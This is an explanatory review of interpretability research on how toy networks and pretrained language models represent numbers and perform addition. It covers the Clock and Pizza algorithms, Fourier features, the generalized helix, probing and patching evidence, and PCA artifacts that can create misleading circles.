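# Toy-model algorithms reappearing in pretrained language models

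## How do small networks add on a circle, and what would count as finding this in a large model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is needed because people specify how a network learns but don't write the procedure it learns. That procedure results from training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are good.

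Researchers' most detailed explanations are of toy networks, small networks they train from scratch on one narrow task so that they can work out the whole algorithm. A common task is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Some toy networks solve this task by placing numbers on circles and combining their angles.

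Pretrained language models, the large networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of general text, and nobody designs them to add on a circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts that researchers have found numbers on several circles in these models too, even when the task is ordinary addition. Whether those findings count as the toy algorithm reappearing depends on what the toy networks do and how close a match one requires.

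### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or numbers. A short number such as 37 is often a single token. The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called the token embedding. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

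Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "8+6=", a head at the equals sign might put a weight of 0.7 on the 8 and 0.3 on the 6, and add the weighted mixture of their information to its own position. The MLP then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, back into the stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The non-linearity matters for arithmetic because weighted sums alone cannot multiply one input by another.

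After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities. The model answers "8+6=" correctly if the token 14 gets the highest logit.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers have three main tools for connecting these vectors to an algorithm. One is the linear probe, a linear predictor trained to read a quantity, such as the last digit of a number, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form, but later layers may not read it. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a large amount of information present in networks, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

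Activation patching changes a model's computation by replacing an activation in one run with its value from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher repeats the Colosseum run, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary.

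Ablation means setting a component or direction to zero or to its average and measuring how much worse the model performs. It can miss a component that has a backup. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen even in an idealised network, where patching any one of several components flips the answer but ablating any one of them leaves it unchanged.

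A proposed mechanism can fit every patching experiment that changes one site at a time and still predict the wrong result when two attention heads change together, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). This matters for addition, where the step of interest is an interaction between two numbers.

### The algorithm for addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The inputs had the form "a b =". The network had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed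 jump that researchers call grokking.

The method is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour spans 30°. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so adding their angles gives 420°. A full turn of 360° returns to the same position, so 420° is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2, which is 8 + 6 modulo 12.

A transformer cannot directly add angles, but it can store a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. In the algorithm below, p is the modulus and w is 2πk/p, where the frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to p wind round the circle.

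1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers form products of these values and combine them into the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this takes only a weighted sum.
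4. The logit of c is the total of these cosines over all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

To add 8 + 6 on the twelve-hour clock, start with the coordinates of 8, (−0.5, −0.87), and of 6, (−1, 0). Step 2 gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. In step 3, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2, scores −1.

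A pair of directions that hold the cosine and sine of a number in this way is a Fourier feature. Its period, here p/k, is the distance after which it repeats. For example, a feature of period 10 has the same values for 7, 17 and 27.

Attention can do the multiplication that step 2 requires, because an attention head multiplies the information at a position by the weight it puts on that position. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the weight on a was close to one half plus a small multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. When the head applies this weight to information that is itself a wave in a, its output contains products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Two of the four heads did this, each at one frequency, and the other two amplified the embeddings.

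### The evidence for it

The first sign was that the embeddings were periodic. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in a sequence. With the embeddings ordered by number, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable. The later parts of the network used five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Periodicity alone would show only that the network stores its inputs on circles. Nanda and colleagues also found that the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consist of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55%. Along each of the ten resulting directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, a single term, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' output. So the neurons represented the angle of the sum, not just the angles of the two inputs. A weighted sum of five cosines,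 as in step 4, explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly worsened performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, each using products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

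Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each using three or four frequencies. The frequencies differed between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. A search for the algorithm in another network should therefore look for the same way of using frequencies rather than the same frequencies.

### Why one frequency is not enough

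With a single frequency, the right answer gets the highest score, but only narrowly. For k = 14, the feature repeats every 113/14, or about 8.07, so a candidate that is wrong by 8 lands almost on the same point as the right answer and scores 0.998 against 1. Other values of k have the same problem. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the 113 numbers at 113 evenly spaced points, in a different order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

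Combining frequencies fixes this because each has different near misses. The table gives the cosine at each of the five frequencies for candidates at several distances from the right answer, along with the unweighted sum.

| Frequency k | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
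| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

Frequency 35 rules out the candidate that is off by 8, and frequency 52 lowers the score of the one that is off by 16. The candidate off by 16 is still the highest-scoring wrong answer, but it reaches only about half the score of the right answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a fuzzy set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the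 others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in its trained networks grow at this rate. This explains how a handful of frequencies can be enough for 113 numbers.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above Clock and showed that circular embeddings are not enough to tell which algorithm a network runs. They trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with constant attention weights, which left the heads unable to multiply, on addition modulo 59. Both designs learned to put numbers on circles, and both could reach perfect accuracy.

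The networks with constant attention average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 (240°) and 6 (180°) lies in the direction of 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point 1, at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza. The network gets the answer by doubling the angle. Twice 30° is 60°, the position of 2, and twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle. MLP neurons can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

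A Clock scores a candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)). A Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is zero when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so a network can't use the midpoint to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Additional circles compensate for this because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

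The factor also offers a way to tell the algorithms apart, because it makes the score of the right answer depend on the gap between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a quantity that is near 0 when the gap alone determines the score and near 1 when the gap is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock network. Goodness of fit is a poorer guide, and a high percentage for one formula is weak evidence until the other has been tested too. On single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variation in the other's scores.

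Small networks do not always learn circular embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained met a strict test for them, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or on more complicated curves.

Later work has questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are really two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and re-examined the original ones. In both designs, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the modulo-113 network as a Clock.

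Much of this disagreement is about where in the network the multiplication happens. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies still simpler networks, with no attention. Each neuron settles on one frequency w and receives the sum cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is an offset that differs between neurons. By a standard identity, this sum equals 2cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2+φ). Squaring it, which stands in for ReLU in the paper's theory, produces a term with the full angle w(a+b) + 2φ. In the trained networks, the output weights had exactly that doubled offset. Each neuron is noisy, but the errors cancel across many neurons with evenly spread offsets, leaving the angle w(a+b).

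So the disc at the neurons' input is compatible with what Nanda and colleagues measured at the neurons' output. The claim that the network converts two angles into the angle of their sum still stands, but the claim that attention does the multiplying, as in a textbook Clock, looks weaker. The Pizza's dependence on the gap also doesn't appear in every network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, whose networks read the two numbers through separate weights, the measure of the gap's irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, which is as Clock-like as any result so far.

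### Three levels of match

Unlike these networks, a pretrained language model has many layers, performs many other tasks, and must produce the full sum, such as 14 for 8 + 6, rather than just a remainder. Looking back on Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of the modulo-113 work, Nanda called its techniques very specific to modular addition and warned that people underestimate how much harder real models are, but still hoped the result would bear on how language models add. A complete match is too much to expect, so it helps to ask separately about representation, computation and causal use.

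The representation matches if the model stores numbers as Fourier features. Researchers can test this by applying a Fourier transform to embeddings or activations and looking for a Fourier spike, a peak at one period, or by training linear probes to read off a number's position on a circle. The generalized helix, a representation proposed for large models, adds a straight line to the circles. A match does not show how the model adds, since Clock and Pizza networks start from the same circles, or even that the model uses the circles. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, one of the six frequencies in the embeddings played no significant part later in the computation, and the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had three extra circles that contributed little to its answers.

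For the computation to match, the model must also combine the features of a and b into features of a + b. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) says that one has to find the product terms that represent the sum, and that periodicity somewhere in the network is not enough. The claim that large models run the Clock algorithm is a claim about this computation. To support it, researchers would need to locate the heads or neurons that combine the features and show that the Clock's formula predicts their behaviour better than the Pizza's formula, or than that of a method that doesn't use circles.

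Causal use means that the model's answers depend on these features and on this way of combining them. In the toy network, ablations established this, because accuracy collapsed without the five frequencies and survived without everything else. The test in a large model has to be equally specific, because patching the entire residual stream at a number's position will change the answer under almost any theory of how the model adds. A more informative experiment would be to change only the period-10 feature, from its value for 7 to its value for 8, and check whether the last digit of the answer goes up by one while the other digits stay the same.

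## Do pretrained language models store numbers as periodic features?

Pretrained language models represent numbers both along something like a line, in order of size, and on circles. The same few periods appear in almost every model that researchers have examined. Circles are clearly useful in a network that only adds modulo 113, because its answers wrap round. They are more surprising in a model that reads prices, dates and page numbers, since ordinary numbers don't wrap round.

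### Fourier spikes in number embeddings

The simplest test is to examine the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They applied a Fourier transform to each embedding dimension and combined the results, which had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They had fine-tuned this copy of GPT-2-XL on addition, but the embeddings of other pretrained models had similar spikes.

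The features with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 all depend only on a number's last digit. Period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, period 10 gives each last digit its own point on the circle, and period 5 gives 2 and 7 the same point. With period 2.5, adding one moves the feature 144° round the circle, so it returns to its start after five steps. It passes through the same five points as period 5, in a different order.

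A model could also store the last digit without circles by giving each digit its own unrelated direction. That would produce spikes of similar size at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues list no spike at 3.33, which suggests that some waves are stronger than others in the embeddings.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the survey to newer models, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. All had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did non-transformer language models, such as Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same spikes, so a spike alone may mean little.

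Fu and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding in eight pretrained models. The table gives the scores for five of these models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
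| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Remainders that depend only on a number's last digit, those for periods 2, 5 and 10, can be read almost perfectly from every model's embeddings. How well the others can be read varies a great deal, but the largest model's embeddings contain nearly all of them.

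Number embeddings in different models have more in common than shared spikes. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They measured which numbers have similar embeddings in each model and checked whether the models agreed. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, although some of the Phi models matched the others less well. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in all eight models. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, so the perfect score partly reflects the cutoff, but other tokens did not show the same agreement.

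Unlike the modulo-113 networks, which each learned their own frequencies, pretrained models represent numbers with periods that fit base 10, the base used for numbers in their training text.

### The generalized helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a formula for the whole representation of a number. They studied three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and did most of the detailed work on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler.

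They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer, which showed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spike at 2 disappears when the number 361 is included, and they treat this analysis as preliminary. They also looked at the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. For numbers from 0 to 99, the position along this direction is close to linear in the number.

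The generalized helix puts the line and the circles together. It models the residual stream at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

The coordinates in B(a) are the number a itself, then a cosine and a sine for each period T. The matrix C holds one direction in the residual stream for each coordinate. With a single period, the points form an ordinary helix, circling as they move along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because its component was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

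To encode 37, we divide it by each period and keep the leftover fraction of a turn. For period 10, 37 is 3.7 turns, and 0.7 of a turn is 252°. The table gives the angles for 37 and two other numbers.

| Period | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 136.8° | 169.2° |

Taking the cosine and sine of each angle gives B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73]. The numbers 37 and 38 are close together on the circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The numbers 37 and 47 coincide on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle of period 100 and on the line. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so one of the nine coordinates carries no information.

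To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark had to find C. They collected the residual stream at the token for a in addition problems with a and b between 0 and 99. At each layer they reduced these activations to their first 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict the components from B(a), and converted the result back to the full residual stream. Most of the fitted directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The main exception was the direction for the linear term, which overlapped with the direction for the sine of period 100.

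### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit could describe structure that the model doesn't use, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix fit with activation patching. Suppose the clean problem is 37 + 25 and the corrupted one is 12 + 25. In the corrupted run, they would replace the activation at the token 12 with the helix's reconstruction of 37, C · B(37), and measure how much the logit of 62 rises. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve.

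They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first was the real activation for the clean number, which shows how much there is to recover. The second kept only the activation's first nine principal components, the third used the circles without the line, and the fourth was a polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth. The table covers addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. It gives the real activation's largest logit increase at any layer, then the largest increase from each other patch as a percentage of that. A figure above 100% means the patch raised the logit more than the real activation did.

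| Task | Real activation (rise in logit) | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

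For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real activation's effect, while a polynomial with the same number of terms recovers 37%. The circles alone recover 82%, so the line contributes little. The helix also beats PCA, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they affect the answer, so the helix captures directions that matter more for addition.

The helix does worse than PCA on multiplication, division and the equation task, and on division it does no better than the polynomial. GPT-J therefore seems to store information about numbers that these tasks require and the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark draw the same conclusion and limit their strongest claim to addition.

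Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls to test whether a helix with nine adjustable coordinates would fit almost anything. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the activation for 37 might be labeled 82, patching in the resulting helix had no useful effect. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still beat PCA. They also fitted a helix of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that layer.

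Patching gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results are good evidence that the information these models need about the number a lies mostly in the directions of the helix. But each patch replaces every coordinate at once, so it cannot show what any single circle does.

### Reading and editing single digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, came closer to testing each circle separately. They first found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the others right. A model that stored only approximate sizes would more often be off by one or two.

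They then trained probes to map the residual stream to a point on a circle for each digit, with the ten digit values spaced 36° apart. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes trained the same way to read the number's digits in another base usually scored no more than 20%. A probe trained to map the entire number to one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

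The probe results are compatible with either a circle for the tens digit or the helix's circle of period 100, because a linear probe can recover the tens digit from the latter. The numbers from 30 to 39 share the point at 108° on the digit circle but spread from 108° to 140.4° on the period-100 circle. If the probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, these numbers fall between 91.8° and 124.2°, and the nearest digit point for all of them is 108°. Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

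For the causal test, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "x + 0 =" and reversed the two directions of one digit's probe at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5 without changing the other digits. For example, editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The answer was exactly right for 15% of edits to the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers came close. Picking a number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, and editing along a line that represents the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time.

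So the digit circles affect the output but give only weak control over it. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, a very large edit, and adding zero only requires the model to copy a number. They suggest the model may have a second representation of the number, or that some of the information is passed on before layer 3.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which was not about addition, also found evidence that models track a number's last digit. It studied attention heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as 2 after 1 or February after January. It found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, and examined one in Pythia-1.4B closely. It analyzed that head's input with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. The direction that mattered most for a number was usually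 shared with other numbers ending in the same digit.

Gould and colleagues found similar directions by training a linear probe to predict the last digit of numerals. The probe also predicted the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 non-numeral items, such as months and number words. Subtracting the direction for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the direction for 7 made the head promote "eighth". For the numbers 20 to 29, such edits worked in 89% of cases when the new digit was larger than the old one. They mostly failed when it was smaller, because the head is also biased toward larger numbers, and they did not work for weekdays or letters. The results for these ten directions show that the head relies on the last digit, but they do not show that the digits lie on a circle.

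### The case for a number line

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) gives a simpler account, in which a linear probe can read a number's size directly. Its probes predict the number's base-2 logarithm. According to Levy and Geva, the predictions correlate strongly with the true values but are rarely exact. The logarithm helps explain how both can be true, because a probe could confuse 800 and 808, which differ by only 0.014 on that scale, and still have an excellent correlation.

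The helix also contains a line, so the disagreement is about whether a line alone is enough, and for exact arithmetic it does not seem to be. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 and got a nearly perfect fit, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on this line and choosing the nearest number, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A small error in position on the line is enough to turn 62 into 63, whereas those two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle of period 2.

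Štefánik and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and word problems. Their probe scores each candidate number from 0 to 999 using sine waves with learned frequencies. Across six models, it identified numbers it had not seen in training with over 90% accuracy in most layers, and it was generally more accurate than a linear probe. Most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on the sums worked much less well on ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted only to short arithmetic prompts.

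### Numbers longer than one token

Most of this evidence concerns numbers that fit in a single token, which go up to 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even within that range, the helix may not extend far, because the line Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J breaks sharply at 100. They take this to mean the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Their addition problems only go up to 99 + 99.

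To represent a longer number, a model has to combine information from several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 and could read the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in seven models. These remainders depend only on the last digit, which is always in the last token, so this result is little evidence that the models combine information across tokens. The remainder modulo 7 depends on the whole number, and the probes for it performed at chance. But most of these models lacked that remainder for single-token numbers too, so this result does not show that they fail to combine information across tokens.

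Štefánik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. From the last token of a long number in Llama 3.2 1B, their periodic probe could read the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and was close to zero for a token five positions back. The model therefore combines neighbouring tokens at one position in a form the probe can read, but only over a short distance.

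Some tokenizers, including Mistral 7B's, split every number into single digits. Levy and Geva used probes to read all the digits of a number from its last position in Mistral 7B, and in the best layer the probes made no mistakes on the 200 test numbers. A model with a single-digit tokenizer can therefore still build digit circles, although it has to assemble them from several tokens first. Researchers know less about how such models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which also splits numbers into single digits, must need extra steps to combine the digits, and they did not test the helix on it.

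## When is a circle or a Fourier spike misleading?

Circles and Fourier spikes can appear in data where no network has computed anything. A random walk looks like a set of smooth waves in a standard kind of plot, and simple counts of numbers in text have the same spikes as language models. A flexible probe can also place a small set, such as the seven weekdays, on a circle in almost any order.

### Why PCA draws circles

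Researchers often look for circles with principal component analysis (PCA), which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. The coordinates depend only on the matrix of dot products between the vectors after subtracting the average vector. The list of coordinates along each direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, meaning that multiplying the list by the matrix only rescales it.

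Suppose that n items form a cycle and that the dot product of items j and k is g(j−k), which depends only on how far apart they are round the cycle. Multiplying the table by a wave that makes m whole turns gives

Σₖ g(j−k) cos(2πmk/n) = cos(2πmj/n) · Σ_d g(d) cos(2πmd/n).

The sine terms cancel because item j is equally similar to the items d places ahead of it and d places behind it. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a constant, λₘ. The matching sine wave is multiplied by the same constant, so the principal components are exactly sines and cosines. Each λₘ is the amount of variation along its wave, and a cosine and a sine with the same m form a circle.

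For example, suppose each weekday has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with the days two away and 0.1 with the days three away. The formula gives λ₁ = 1.35, λ₂ = 0.54 and λ₃ = 0.30. PCA then places the days in order on a perfect circle, which accounts for 62% of the variation, although the example involves no weekday arithmetic.

Real text has this kind of symmetry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) found that how often two months occur near each other depends mostly on the time between them. It derived the circle of months from this fact and found the circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Those embeddings learn only from which words occur together and have no layers that could perform addition. The same circle appears in large language models.

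Numbers and years form an open chain rather than a cycle, so the items at the ends have neighbours on only one side. The waves remain, but the chain no longer contains a whole number of them. Karkada and colleagues worked out the case where similarity decays exponentially with distance. If similarity falls to about 37% over half the length of a long chain, their formula gives a first component with about 0.65 of a wave and a second with about 1.05, which form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

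GPT-2 may offer an example of a misleading shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) cites earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape that has no causal role.

### Phantom oscillations

Even a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction, produces these waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, the first principal component is half a wave, the second a full wave, the third one and a half waves, and so on. The kth component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. They simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves closely matched the prediction. Plotting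 the first component against the second gives a parabola.

Such patterns have misled researchers in several fields. hardmath123's *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) describes a 2016 paper whose plots of a network's weights during training showed unexplained loops, and a 1994 book on human genetics that reported periodic effects. Populations that live near each other tend to be genetically similar, and Frichot, Schoville and colleagues warn in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012) that the resulting periodic shapes can obscure traces of real migrations.

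In neuroscience, Shinn named the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording's commentary on that article, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), explains that the phantoms arise from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from signals that are shifted relative to one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) illustrates the effect of shifts with neurons that all have the same bell-shaped response at slightly different times. Shifting a curve slightly is almost the same as adding a multiple of its derivative, so PCA finds extra components that resemble the bell curve's first and second derivatives, and these look like successive waves.

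Real structure can still be distinguishable from a phantom. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons, and PCA showed these numbers on a helix. They note that phantom oscillations have a characteristic pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. They give three reasons to think that their helix is more than that:

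- The networks kept most of their accuracy when the researchers removed all but a few principal components. This is the weakest of the three, because a phantom wave also records roughly where a number lies in the order, and the binding energy the networks predict grows roughly in line with the number of particles.
- The proton embeddings separate even numbers from odd ones. This is better evidence, because an even-odd pattern changes at every step. It has the highest possible frequency, to which smooth similarity would give the least variance.
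- Changing the shape of the helix changed the predictions in a regular way. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions.

The same reasoning applies to numbers in language models. Over the numbers from 0 to 999, a feature with period 10 completes 100 cycles. If the similarity between numbers' representations simply faded with the distance between the numbers, most of the variance would be in waves that span a large part of the range. That fading therefore cannot explain the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

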